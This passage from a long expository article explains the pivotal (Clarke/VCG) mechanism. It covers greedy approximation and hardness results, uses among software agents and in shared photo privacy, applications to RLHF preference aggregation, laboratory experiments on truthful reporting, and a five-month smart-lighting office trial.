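Emil gets 4 from this choice. He pays nothing, because Dora would get 6 with or without him. But if he reports that Centre is worth 1 to him, the totals become 6, 5 and 6. The procedure now starts with North and adds South. Emil gets 6 and still pays nothing, so he gains 2 by lying.

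If Emil reports honestly, an exact search picks the set that maximises his true value plus Dora's reported value, so he can't gain by lying. A greedy search may miss that set, and Emil gains by lying whenever a false report leads the search to a set with a higher total.

Emil's lie also helps the group, as any profitable lie must if everyone else is honest. But to find it, he has to know how the organiser searches and roughly what Dora will report. Suppose instead that Dora's children would use both playgrounds, so Centre is worth 3 to her on top of the 6 from North. If everyone reports honestly, the organiser now chooses Centre and North, the best pair, with a total of 13. If Emil tells the same lie, the organiser chooses North and South, and Emil pays 3 and ends up with 3 instead of the 4 he would get by being honest.

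### Choosing k items out of m

Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, called the general task the *combinatorial public project problem*. A group must choose exactly k of m candidate items for everyone to share. Each person's values are *submodular*, meaning an item adds less value the more items the group already has. Extra items never make anyone worse off. Their examples range from electing a kibbutz committee to designing a network.

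If the organiser knows everyone's values, the greedy procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. At each step, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap to the best total. Items add less as the set grows, so one of those k items would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy procedure picks an item that adds at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is less than 37%. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) notes that no fast procedure can guarantee more if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

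With unlimited computing power, the pivotal mechanism would get people to report honestly and achieve 100% of the best total. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that when the number of candidate items, m, is large, no fast strategy-proof rule without randomness can guarantee much more than 1/√m of that total. For 10,000 items, that is about 1%.

*Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) proves this limit in two settings. If people can have any submodular values, communicating those values can take an enormous number of messages, and the limit applies to every rule that uses fewer, however much computing power it has. If values have short descriptions, the proof assumes that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

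The proof first shows that, for two people, every strategy-proof rule maximises a weighted sum of values plus fixed bonuses, as in Roberts' theorem. Such a rule must find the set with the highest total among all those it could ever choose. If it can choose only a few sets, all of them may be poor for some values people could have. If it can choose many, the Sauer–Shelah lemma from combinatorics implies that they include every combination of some sizeable group of items. The rule would then have to solve a smaller version of the original hard problem exactly.

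Researchers then tried randomized rules, which can make honesty the best choice on average over their own coin tosses. This is enough for people who don't mind risk. Researchers also considered simpler *coverage* values, where each item provides certain benefits and getting the same benefit twice adds nothing. Buchfuhrer, Schapira and Singer (2010) studied coverage and other classes of values, and found that the 1/√m limit holds for coverage values if the rule is deterministic.

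| Requirements for a fast rule | Values | Share of the best total it can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser knows the values | Submodular | 63% |
| Strategy-proof, no chance, exactly k items | Submodular or coverage | About 1/√m |
| Honesty best on average, exactly k items | Coverage | No fixed share |
| Honesty best on average, at most k items | Coverage | 63% |

The third row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012), which uses a stronger assumption about hard problems, and the fourth from the 2011 paper on randomised mechanisms. Letting the organiser choose fewer than k items makes no difference when the values are known, because extra items never do harm. But it gives a random rule enough freedom to make honesty the best strategy. This benefit doesn't extend to all submodular values. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial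 Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) proves that the 1/√m limit still applies to rules where honesty is best whatever the random choices turn out to be, even when the rule may choose fewer items.

All these limits describe the worst case as the number of candidates grows. A town with 50 proposals can let the computer run for three hours, if residents have a short way to state their values for ten billion sets.

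### A shorter list of outcomes

An organiser can also make the task manageable by shortening the list of outcomes and finding the exact best one that remains. Honest reporting is still the best strategy with five outcomes instead of ten billion, as long as the organiser fixes the list before seeing any reports.

For example, the town could sort its 50 facilities into five packages of ten and let residents report a value for each package. Because values overlap, the separate values of the five packages add up to at least the value of all 50 facilities together. The best package is therefore worth at least a fifth of all 50, and so at least a fifth of the best possible set of ten. If k is small, it is better to offer m sets, each with one candidate item and a fixed choice of others to fill it up. The best of these is worth at least 1/k of the optimum. For any k, the better of these two simple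 methods guarantees roughly 1/√m of the optimum or more, which is close to the limit that Papadimitriou and colleagues proved.

Planners who know their town can draft a list of thousands of sensible packages and will usually do much better than 20%. But they can't run the greedy procedure on residents' reports and add the result to the list, because residents would then gain by influencing the list.

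### Votes among automated agents

Much of the work on applying the mechanism to shared decisions concerns software, which can calculate values and payments for decisions too small or too frequent for people to work out by hand.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed the Clarke tax as a way for automated agents to agree on what to do without negotiating. The outcomes are possible next states of the world. In their example, three agents want different arrangements of coloured blocks, and they vote on six candidate arrangements. Each agent reports a value for each one, which it can calculate in several ways:

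- If an agent gives its full value to arrangements that meet its goal and zero to the rest, the agent with the most valuable goal wins and pays a tax of 3.
- If it gives partial credit for each part of the goal, the same arrangement wins, but the tax is only 1.5.
- If it subtracts the cost of reaching its goal from that arrangement, a compromise one move away from everyone's goal wins, and nobody pays.

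Ephrati and Rosenschein's agents don't need a currency, because their taxes can take the form of work towards other agents' goals. The agents split into groups with unrelated interests, and each group's taxes go to agents outside it, as when the two offices swap their surpluses.

The agents' goals also determine which arrangements are on the list, which creates the problem described above. Ephrati and Rosenschein argue that agents have no reason to misstate their goals if the list contains every combination of goals to which no other goal can be added without a contradiction. But if the program that draws up the list also removes all but the best candidates, an agent can get its preferred arrangement by claiming a larger goal. Agents can also gain by declaring false goals if the work is divided according to declared goals.

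The paper presents a design with worked examples but no measurements. It leaves open the problems of coalitions and of agents that keep switching groups to avoid their debts. A follow-up, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, lists as further drawbacks that agents have to reveal their preferences and that somebody has to count the votes centrally.

### One privacy setting for a shared photo

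Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, applied the Clarke tax to photos that show several people. The outcomes are privacy settings, and everyone in the photo whom the uploader accepts as a co-owner reports a value for each one. They pay in credits, which they earn by uploading photos and sharing ownership of them. One of the paper's examples has three co-owners:

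| Co-owner | Owners only | Contacts | Public | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7 | 6 | |

Squicciarini and colleagues built a working version for Facebook with two settings, one for co-owners and one for friends. They measured only how long the calculation took, which was at most about three milliseconds for 2 to 12 co-owners. They did not test whether people would report honestly or accept the results. People would have to put a number on the privacy of every photo, so the design includes a feature that suggests the setting the same people chose for a similar photo, but the Facebook version didn't include it.

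The credits have the weaknesses of any points scheme, and an uploader could collect extra credits by tagging their own second account as a co-owner. The paper also wrongly states that an option that would beat every other in a vote always wins. Bright is such an option in the office example, but it doesn't win.

In *PANO*, Ulusoy and Yolum (2018) had software agents bid on users' behalf. They changed the tax so that it falls on the agents whose settings win.

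### Training one language model for people who disagree

A language model that many people use is also a shared outcome. Developers often tune such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare answers, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that standard training implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Labelers who disagree therefore have a reason to exaggerate, because a labeler can hurt a strong rival to their favourite answer by ranking it below answers that nobody wants.

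Two papers from 2024 applied VCG payments to this problem. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the outcome is a probability for each possible answer to a question, and each labeler reports the probabilities they want. The paper gives an example with two answers in which a labeler gains by lying. One labeler wants probabilities of 60% and 40%, and all the others want 20% and 80%. One possible rule takes the lowest probability anyone reports for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives about 33% and 67%. If the first labeler instead reports about 87% and 13%, the result is the 60% and 40% they wanted, however many other labelers there are.

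Park and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a best strategy if the organiser instead picks the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports and charges each labeler the pivotal payment. They suggest that a government could collect the payments as a tax or a company could deduct them from labelers' pay. Their experiments didn't test the payments. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, but standard numerical methods find the minimum easily, so the organiser doesn't need an approximation like the greedy one.

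In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the outcome is the tuned model. Groups such as hospitals or company departments share one model, and each reports its number of members and a reward model. They pay the company that does the tuning, which maximises the groups' total expected reward minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. This penalty acts like the fixed bonuses in Roberts' theorem.

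Without payments, a group that assigns every answer a positive reward, but not all the same reward, can always gain by reporting a lower score for its least favourite answer. With pivotal payments, a group's best strategy is to report both its preferences and its size truthfully. If errors distort the reward models by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

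Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, to find what the others would have chosen without it. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early. This doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because the extra runs determine only the Groves term, but it may make a payment negative. Reusing versions saved during the main run requires no extra training, but they depend on the group's own report, so the honesty guarantee no longer holds exactly. The theorem also assumes that the main run finds the best possible model, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

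Their experiments avoided this last problem by choosing from a fixed list of models. To make the list, the researchers tuned versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, for one goal each and blended them in different proportions. Two simulated groups disagreed about harmlessness and humour, or about two qualities of a summary. A group could get a model it liked better by claiming more members or exaggerating the disagreement, but the higher payment always outweighed the gain. This follows from the theory when the search is exact, so the experiments mainly show that groups can gain by lying when there are no payments. In a real service, the groups would supply the reward models behind the blends, so their reports would affect which models were on the list.

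Neither scheme fully measures how much people care. Park and colleagues use the same distance formula for every labeler. Sun and colleagues rescale each group's rewards to a common range, so a group can gain weight only by having more members. Both schemes also treat a unit of reward as a fixed amount of money.

### Later work on language models

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered payments impractical in many cases and asked what is possible without them. They showed that a single strategic labeler can ruin an existing method by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. They also proved that with k labelers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which also explains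 why choosing without money is hard in general.

They avoid this by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others. Their method estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature and uses the median weight for each feature, so exaggerating has little effect, as with the median brightness. Because the estimates are uncertain, labelers can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when each labeler makes n comparisons that cover the range of possible answers well.

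*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses both approaches, along with older methods that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Those methods were designed to get honest opinions, whereas the VCG payments also deal with people who want to influence the result.

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) extends payments to training that several parties carry out together. At each step, each party reports how it would like to adjust the shared model. With the payments, a party can expect to gain at most a small amount ε by lying throughout training, but only if the others are honest.

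Language models can also report values, as Ephrati and Rosenschein's agents did. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG mechanisms fail for such agents because the same model can rank the same options differently when its prompt changes. It proves that, for any payment rule, some choice of prompts makes honest reporting no longer a best strategy. This is a concern when a model's answers are taken to define what it wants. It is less of a problem when an agent bids for a person whose values stay the same, because the usual proof that honesty is a best strategy applies to that person's payoff. A badly worded prompt can then cause a mistaken report that leaves the person worse off, but it doesn't make lying profitable.

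Some researchers would rather not choose a single outcome. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods that make a model reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training several reward models for different parts of the population, or adapting a shared model to each user using a handful of their preferences. Park and colleagues tested a similar idea on summaries rated by five workers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reward models tailored to individuals or clusters of workers predicted their choices better than a single shared one.

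When each person has their own model, one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate their preferences. VCG payments matter when people have to share a model. Park and colleagues thought a regulator might require sharing, and Sun and colleagues expected the cost of training separate models to force it.

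## Laboratory tests of truthful reporting

Honesty can be someone's best strategy without their realising it. To find out how often people do realise it, economists have run experiments in which they assign the values themselves. The experimenter might tell a participant that a project is worth 8 points to them, collect a report, and then pay them money for the points they have left after the decision and the payments. Because the experimenter assigned the value, they can check the report against it, which nobody can do for a real bridge or office.

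Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran the first well-controlled test of the pivotal mechanism, with groups of five or ten people. Each person knew what a project was worth to them, which could be negative, but not what it was worth to the others. Fewer than 10% of reports were truthful, and thirteen of twenty participants never reported their true value. The misreporting did much more harm than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they left the reason open. They wrote that they "do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

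Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, compared two ways of presenting the mechanism. When participants had only an explanation of the rule, 16% of reports were truthful. When they also had a table showing what they would earn for each combination of reports, 47% were truthful. Some of the untruthful reporting without the table was therefore due to confusion, but more than half of the reports were untruthful even with it.

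### Misreports that cost nothing

Kawagoe and Mori also pointed out that the incentive to report truthfully is weak. Strategy-proofness guarantees that no lie does better than the truth, but many lies do just as well. In the office example, Ana ends up with 2 points whether she reports 5 for Medium or any other number above 3.

The values from a later experiment show how common this is. Two people, A and B, decide on a project worth −6 to A and 8 to B. The project goes ahead if their reports add up to zero or more. Once A has reported, B can get only one of two payoffs.

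| A's report | B's payoff if the project goes ahead | B's payoff if it doesn't | Reports that give B the better payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0 | anything below 10 |
| −6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0 | 6 or more |
| −2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0 | 2 or more |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | −3 or more |

Reporting the true value of 8 gives B the better payoff in every row, but so does reporting 6, 7 or 9. Even a report of 20 lowers B's payoff only if A reports −9 or lower.

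Participants learn little from experience under these conditions. In a group of ten whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, consider a member with a value of 0.2 who reports 0.7. By a normal approximation, the lie changes the decision in about one round in nine, and the member loses an average of 0.03 per round. In the other rounds, the member earns the same as with an honest report and has no reason to change the report.

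Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested whether this weakness matters by comparing the pivotal mechanism with another VCG mechanism in which almost any mistake costs money. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), give a full account of the experiment. In the second mechanism, two people choose a level of something, and their favourite levels are 12 and 17. Each loses the square of the distance between their favourite and the chosen level. Each reports a favourite, the group gets the average of the two reports, and each person pays the loss that the other's report implies. If the person with a favourite of 12 reports r and the other reports s, the first person's payoff is

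−[(r − 12)² + (s − 12)²] / 2

The other person's report affects only the second term, so misreporting by d lowers one's payoff by d²/2 whatever the other person does. The Groves term here is zero, but any other Groves term would give the same incentives. In the experiment, levels and payoffs were whole numbers, so a mistake of one step sometimes left the payoff unchanged, while larger mistakes always lowered it.

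Cason and colleagues ran each mechanism with 20 people in Tokyo in 1998 and 20 at Purdue University in the United States in 2003. Participants played eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, with a new partner each time, which gave 180 pairings for each mechanism. Each participant saw only a table of their own payoffs, not the mechanism's rule. The table had 25 numbered options for the participant and 25 for their partner. In the tables for the pivotal mechanism, the true value and the whole number just below it tied for best.

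| Result | Pivotal mechanism | Reporting a favourite level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both people chose a best option | 90 pairings (50%) | 146 pairings (81%) |
| Implied rate for individuals | about 71% | about 90% |

The second row assumes that partners' choices were independent, and makes the figures easier to compare with the rates for individuals in other studies.

The result supports the idea that people learn to be honest when dishonesty lowers their payoff. However, the favourite-level table was also easier to read. Its payoffs always peak at the same option and fall on either side. In the pivotal table, each row has two flat stretches, and a reader has to compare many rows to find the option that is always on the higher one. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from mistakes from the effect of a more readable table.

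Most of the misreports under the pivotal mechanism did no harm. In 60 of the other 90 pairings, the project went ahead as it should have, and neither person could have gained by changing their own report. In the remaining 30, a sixth of all pairings, the project should have gone ahead but did not. By the later rounds, about nine pairs in ten had reached a combination of reports where neither person could gain by changing alone. They had learned to avoid reports that hurt themselves, but not necessarily to report truthfully.

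Economists call such a combination a *Nash equilibrium*, and the pivotal mechanism has many bad ones. If A reports −15 and B reports 0, the project fails. A has no reason to change its report, and B could reverse the outcome only by reporting 15 or more and paying 15 for something worth 8. Saijo and Yamato count 327 equilibria among the 625 possible pairs of choices. The project fails in 165 of them, and participants ended up in one of these bad equilibria only once.

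Saijo and Yamato also noticed that a bad equilibrium can leave the pair with more money than honesty does. If both are honest, A loses 6 from the project, and B gains 8 and pays a tax of 6, so together they are 4 points worse off than without the project. If they report −15 and 0, the project fails, nobody pays a tax, and they lose nothing. This gives two people who meet repeatedly a reason to move away from honest reports.

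### Groups that chose well without being honest

Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, studied larger groups of five people choosing a quantity of a public good. Each group played 50 rounds together, and each person knew only their own values. Person i's value for y units was bᵢy − aᵢy², where aᵢ and bᵢ differed between people, and each unit cost 100. The best quantity was 4.81 units. Healy tested five mechanisms with four groups each, using undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology who earned about 40 to 50 cents per decision. They had a calculator that showed what they would earn from any reports they typed in, instead of a payoff table.

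| Mechanism | What a person pays | Predicted quantity | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary contribution | The cost of the units they add | 1 | Too little |
| Proportional tax | A fifth of the total cost | 6 | Too much |
| Groves–Ledyard | A fifth, plus a penalty for straying from the others' average | 4.81 | Settled near the best quantity |
| Walker | A price per unit that two other members' messages determine | 4.81 | Swung widely |
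| VCG | A fifth, plus the pivotal tax | 4.81 | Closest to the best quantity |

The VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the five, followed by Groves–Ledyard. The average quantity under VCG was statistically indistinguishable from the best quantity in 43 of the 50 rounds. In theory, Walker's mechanism should leave everyone better off than having no public good. But in 38 of the 50 rounds its average efficiency was not significantly higher than that of having no public good, and in four of those 38 it was significantly lower.

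The VCG groups did this although only 54% of their reports were fully truthful, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds. Half of the 20 participants were fully truthful in at least nine of the last ten rounds, three never were, and three more were truthful only twice in 50 rounds. Every group included at least one person who almost never reported truthfully, so no group had all five members report truthfully in any of the 200 rounds.

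The decisions were still good because the mechanism uses little of what people report. Each person reports both a and b, but the chosen quantity y depends on the value these imply for the next unit at that quantity, b − 2ay. A person with a = 1 and b = 34 values the next unit at 24.4 when the group has 4.81 units. Reporting a = 2 and b = 43.6 implies the same value, so the group buys the same quantity and the person earns the same amount. Infinitely many false reports have this property, and they lie on a straight line through the true values of a and b.

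Healy found that the misreports clustered around that line. Half of them lay within 1.3 degrees of the line that would have been best against the others' average reports over the previous five rounds. The match was about as close when he left out people who had changed only one of the two numbers. In the last 12 rounds, 94% of the groups' combinations of reports left every member within 5 francs, less than a cent, of what they could have earned by reporting honestly. Participants seem to have tried numbers in the calculator until they found some that paid well.

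The line of best responses rotates around the true report as the others' reports change, so only the true report is always a best response. Somebody who is unsure what the others will report therefore has a strict incentive to be honest. Healy's groups had the same members for 50 rounds, which gave people a fairly good idea of what the others would report and weakened that incentive.

Misreports did more harm in the Mannheim experiment on choosing a decision rule, where they left groups considerably worse off, although that mechanism was not strategy-proof. The kind of options available may also partly explain the difference. When a group can choose any quantity, a small misreport changes the quantity slightly and does the group little harm. In a yes-or-no decision, a small misreport usually changes nothing but occasionally reverses the decision.

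### The pivotal mechanism against a collection

An organiser put off by these rates could ask for contributions instead. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, compared the two approaches with pairs of people who each had 20 units of money. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person, here called Lea, and 13 to the other, Max. Each person knew both values.

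Under the pivotal mechanism, the project goes ahead if the reported values add up to at least its cost of 20, which Lea and Max split equally. Lea values the project at 9 and Max values it at 13, so together they gain 2 from it. Without Max's report, the project would not go ahead, because Lea's value is 1 less than her share of the cost. Max therefore pays a tax of 1. Without Lea's report, the project would still go ahead, because Max's value is more than his share, so Lea pays no tax.

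| Outcome | Lea | Max | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No project | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Pivotal mechanism, honest reports | 9 + 20 − 10 = 19 | 13 + 20 − 11 = 22 | 41 |
| Contributions of 8 and 12 | 9 + 20 − 8 = 21 | 13 + 20 − 12 = 21 | 42 |

Half of the project's net gain disappears in tax, and Lea would have been better off without the project.

In the voluntary version, which works like the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, each person offers an amount. If the offers total at least 20, the project goes ahead and each person pays what they offered. Otherwise nobody pays. People can fail to coordinate, because if each expects the other to offer nothing, neither has a reason to offer much. Lea gains nothing by offering 9 or more, and Max gains nothing by offering 13 or more, so their highest sensible whole-number offers are 8 and 12, which add up to exactly 20.

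Participants played 20 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round. In the main treatments, Homma and colleagues explained the rule with worked examples and a short test. In additional treatments, they gave participants payoff tables for themselves and their partner instead of the rule. The table shows how many of the 20 people in each role made the predicted choice either in all of the last ten rounds or in at least 80% of all rounds.

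| Treatment | People in Lea's role | People in Max's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions, rule explained | 18 | 17 |
| Contributions, payoff tables | 20 | 16 |
| Pivotal mechanism, rule explained | 12 | 15 |
| Pivotal mechanism, payoff tables | 11 | 14 |

Payoff tables didn't help here, unlike in Kawagoe and Mori's experiment. With only two people, known values and worked examples, the rule may have been clear enough without them.

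Contributions more often led to a Pareto-efficient result, more often left both people at least as well off as without the project, and gave the pair more money. These differences were significant with or without payoff tables. Decision efficiency did not differ significantly when participants learned the rule. With payoff tables, the pivotal mechanism did better on this measure, because the project went ahead in at least 370 of 400 pairings, compared with 316 for contributions. Homma and colleagues concluded that contributions are the better choice in practice. The final report on their research grant, KAKEN's *Mechanism Design in Public Project Decision Problems*, suggests that such advantages help explain why real groups so often rely on voluntary payments.

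That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used in the experiment. With honest reports, the pivotal mechanism could not have outperformed contributions on Pareto efficiency or on leaving everyone better off, because Max always owes a tax and Lea always loses 1. The tax is also unusually large, at 50% of the net gain. In Healy's groups, five honest people would have paid about 12 francs in taxes on a net gain of 486, or about 2.4%. Contributions also had the advantage of an obvious solution, since offers of 8 and 12 leave both people with 21.

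Knowing each other's values also matters more for contributions than for the pivotal mechanism, because a person has to guess how much the other will contribute. An early version of the paper, by Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), includes treatments in which people knew only their own payoffs, the situation for which Clarke designed his tax. In those treatments, the pivotal mechanism made the right decision more often, while contributions more often left both people no worse off. The two did not differ significantly in Pareto efficiency or in the money the pair kept.

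Collections among other groups have had mixed results. Marks and Croson (1999), which Homma and colleagues cite in a 2018 version of the paper, found that groups funded a worthwhile project only 48% of the time when members knew each other's values and 54% when they didn't. Bagnoli and McKee had reported 87% for groups of five in 1991, but Homma and colleagues think that study was flawed, partly because its experimenters ran several groups in the same room and announced every group's payments.

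### Caring about the other person's payoff

Lea's choices in the pivotal mechanism show how people report when their report doesn't change their own payoff but affects someone else's. If Max reports 12 or 13, Lea gets 19 from any report of 8 or more, but her report determines Max's tax.

| Lea's report | Lea's payoff | Max's payoff | Lost in tax | Times chosen, out of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
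| 8 | 19 | 21 | 2 | 224 |
| 9 (honest) | 19 | 22 | 1 | 72 |
| 10 | 19 | 23 | 0 | 70 |

The last column is from the treatment with payoff tables. Both 8 and 9 are best strategies for Lea, because they give her the same payoff whatever Max reports. Homma and colleagues therefore counted both as correct, although only 9 is truthful. Only 18% of people in Lea's role and 40% of those in Max's reported exactly truthfully, compared with the 74% and 82% who chose a best strategy. Some of the variation between experiments comes from differences like this in what the researchers counted.

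The table also shows that a misreport can leave the pair better off than honesty. If Lea exaggerates slightly, Max pays no tax and the pair keeps the whole gain of 2. If she understates by 1, as most people did, the tax doubles and the pair ends up with 40, the same as with no project. In 186 of the 400 pairings, Lea reported 8 and Max reported 12 or 13, so the project went ahead and the tax equaled the pair's whole gain.

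Homma and colleagues suggest that people who overstated in Lea's role may have wanted to help their partner, which cost them nothing. They attribute some of the understatement in Max's role to a dislike of unequal payoffs. If Max reports 10 or less, the project fails and both people keep 20, so he gives up 1 or 2 units to make their payoffs equal. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person who is ahead loses β for each unit of the lead. When Lea is honest, Max's payoff of 22 against her 19 is worth 22 − 3β to him, which is less than 20 if β is above 2/3.

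The same dislike could explain why people in Lea's role chose 8 three times as often as 9, since choosing 8 narrows Max's lead from 3 to 2. But 8 is also the lowest number that ties for best, so someone reading a table from the bottom up would find it first. Only a few participants clearly acted against their own interest. In the payoff-table treatment, two of the 20 people in Max's role repeatedly reported too little, while 14 stuck to their best strategies.

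This matters for groups whose members know each other better than strangers in a laboratory do. A colleague who can see that Max pays a tax because of her may well inflate her report to spare him, and the two would not need to discuss it.

### Advice and simpler formats

If people misreport because they can't see that honesty is best, an organiser could tell them. Masuda, Sakai and colleagues tested this in an auction at Osaka University (*A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, 2019). Three bidders competed for two identical objects in each of 25 rounds, using a version of Vickrey's auction in which honest bids are a best strategy. Before bidding, some participants received a note saying that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their true values, whatever the others did, and asking them to consider carefully whether this was true.

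| Bids | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the true value | about 20% | 47% |
| Above it | 63% | 45% |
| Below it | 16% | 8% |

Participants might have followed the advice just to please the experimenter. To check this, Masuda and colleagues gave the same note to people in an auction where winners pay their own bids, which makes the advice wrong. Honest bidding rose by only about 3 percentage points in that auction, so most of the effect in the Vickrey auction came from people who saw that the advice was good.

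People can understand a rule without knowing how to respond to it. Before the Vickrey auction, more than 60% of the participants answered all 17 quiz questions about the rule correctly, yet without advice only a fifth of the bids were honest. The advice helped people who understood the rule well more than it helped the others. According to Masuda and colleagues, Guillen and Hakimov (2018) found in a matching experiment that announcing strategy-proofness made people more honest, while describing the mechanism in detail made them less honest.

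Changing the format can also make the best choice easier to see. In Li (2017), people played their best strategy significantly more often in an auction with a rising price than in a sealed-bid Vickrey auction. With a rising price, a bidder decides only whether to stay in. While the price is below their value, staying in can't lose them money and dropping out earns them nothing, so they don't have to think about what the others might do.

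These tests concern auctions, so applying them to a shared outcome takes some care. Advice that truthful reporting is best should carry over well, because it takes only a sentence on the form and the payments create the same kind of incentive. But the advice is true only for people acting alone, and allies who can talk beforehand may work out that lying together leaves them better off. A rising price is harder to copy. Every bidder in an auction faces the same price, but in the office Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a different price for each light setting, and those prices depend on the others' reports.

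An organiser may also be able to make people lose more from mistakes by offering a range of levels instead of a few options. With three light settings, Ana can be several points off in her report for Medium and lose nothing. With a dimmer, if each person's loss is the squared distance from their favourite level, someone in a group of n who misreports their favourite by d loses d²/n, whatever the others report. The same incentive led 81% of Cason and colleagues' pairs to report well. It weakens as the group grows, since 100 people sharing one dimmer would each lose only 1 point by misreporting by 10. It also relies on squared distance being a fair description of how much people dislike the wrong light.

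## Lighting and temperature in shared rooms

In a real office, unlike in the laboratory, people have other things to do besides report, and the experimenter doesn't know what each outcome is worth to them. The closest thing to a field test of the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo is smartSDH, a system that Konstantakopoulos and colleagues used to control the ceiling lights of an open-plan university office in California for about five months.

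Twenty-seven people took part. The researchers call them employees in one passage and undergraduates in another, but many were probably graduate students, since half were aged 22 to 25 and the rest were older. The system ran separately in each of the office's several lighting zones from 9 am to 5 pm, after which the ordinary switches worked again.

Each person logged in to a web page that checked the browser's location to confirm they were in the office. They picked a favourite from three settings, Normal, Bright and Very Bright (33%, 67% and 100% of full brightness), and stated how many points, from 0 to 100, they would pay to have it for an hour instead of each of the other two. The mechanism needs only these two numbers because only the differences between a person's values affect the choice. People could change their reports at any time.

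The system picked the setting with the lowest total cost to the people logged in, and recalculated it whenever someone logged in, logged out or changed a report. It treated every payment as an hourly rate, so someone earning 200 points an hour for 30 minutes received 100.

### A wage for taking part

Because nobody could escape the light by refusing to take part, Konstantakopoulos and colleagues wanted everyone to be better off than under the default lighting. They described each person's preferences as costs between 0 and a maximum, λmax, which was 100 points. With n people logged in, person i received

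n × λmax − (the others' total reported cost of the chosen setting)

points per hour. The first term is the Groves term, and it works like a flat wage. After subtracting their own cost, an honest person is left with n × λmax minus the whole group's cost. That can't be negative, because no individual cost exceeds λmax. The default setting gives a person no points and may have a cost, so it can't leave them with more than zero. Everyone is therefore at least as well off with the system as without it.

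This guarantee is expensive. In the office example, suppose each person's cost is 10 minus their value, so the maximum cost is 10 and the wage is 30. The last column shows the lowest payments that make everyone willing to take part if the lights would otherwise be set to Bright.

| Person | Cost of Medium | Others' cost of Medium | Points received | Points received, cheapest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
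| Ana | 5 | 9 | 21 | −3 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Cleo | 5 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | | 62 | 4 |

The organiser pays 62 points, although 4 would have been enough to satisfy everyone. Measuring costs from each person's favourite setting, as the web page did, lowers the reported costs but raises the total payment to 76 points.

The researchers could have used the cheaper rule, since they describe full brightness as the office's normal operation and everyone was already reporting a cost for that setting. But that rule takes points from people like Ana. The researchers discuss letting some people pay in, but only by giving up the promise that everyone gains. They thought this would require forcing people to take part, which is hardly possible in an academic study. The cheaper rule keeps the promise, because Ana gains more from the change in lighting than she pays. She could have paid if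 everyone had been given some points at the start.

The wage also rises with the number of people logged in. Someone alone in a zone earned 100 points an hour, while five people who all wanted the same setting earned 500 each. So people in busy zones collected points faster for reasons unrelated to lighting, though this doesn't affect what anyone should report once logged in.

### What five months of reports showed

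Participants could earn extra points by filling in a short survey about the system, as often as they liked. It asked them to rate their satisfaction with that day's light and with the incentives on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average satisfaction | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–15 | Weeks 16–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the light | 3.44 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| With the incentives | 3.57 | 3.16 | 3.24 |

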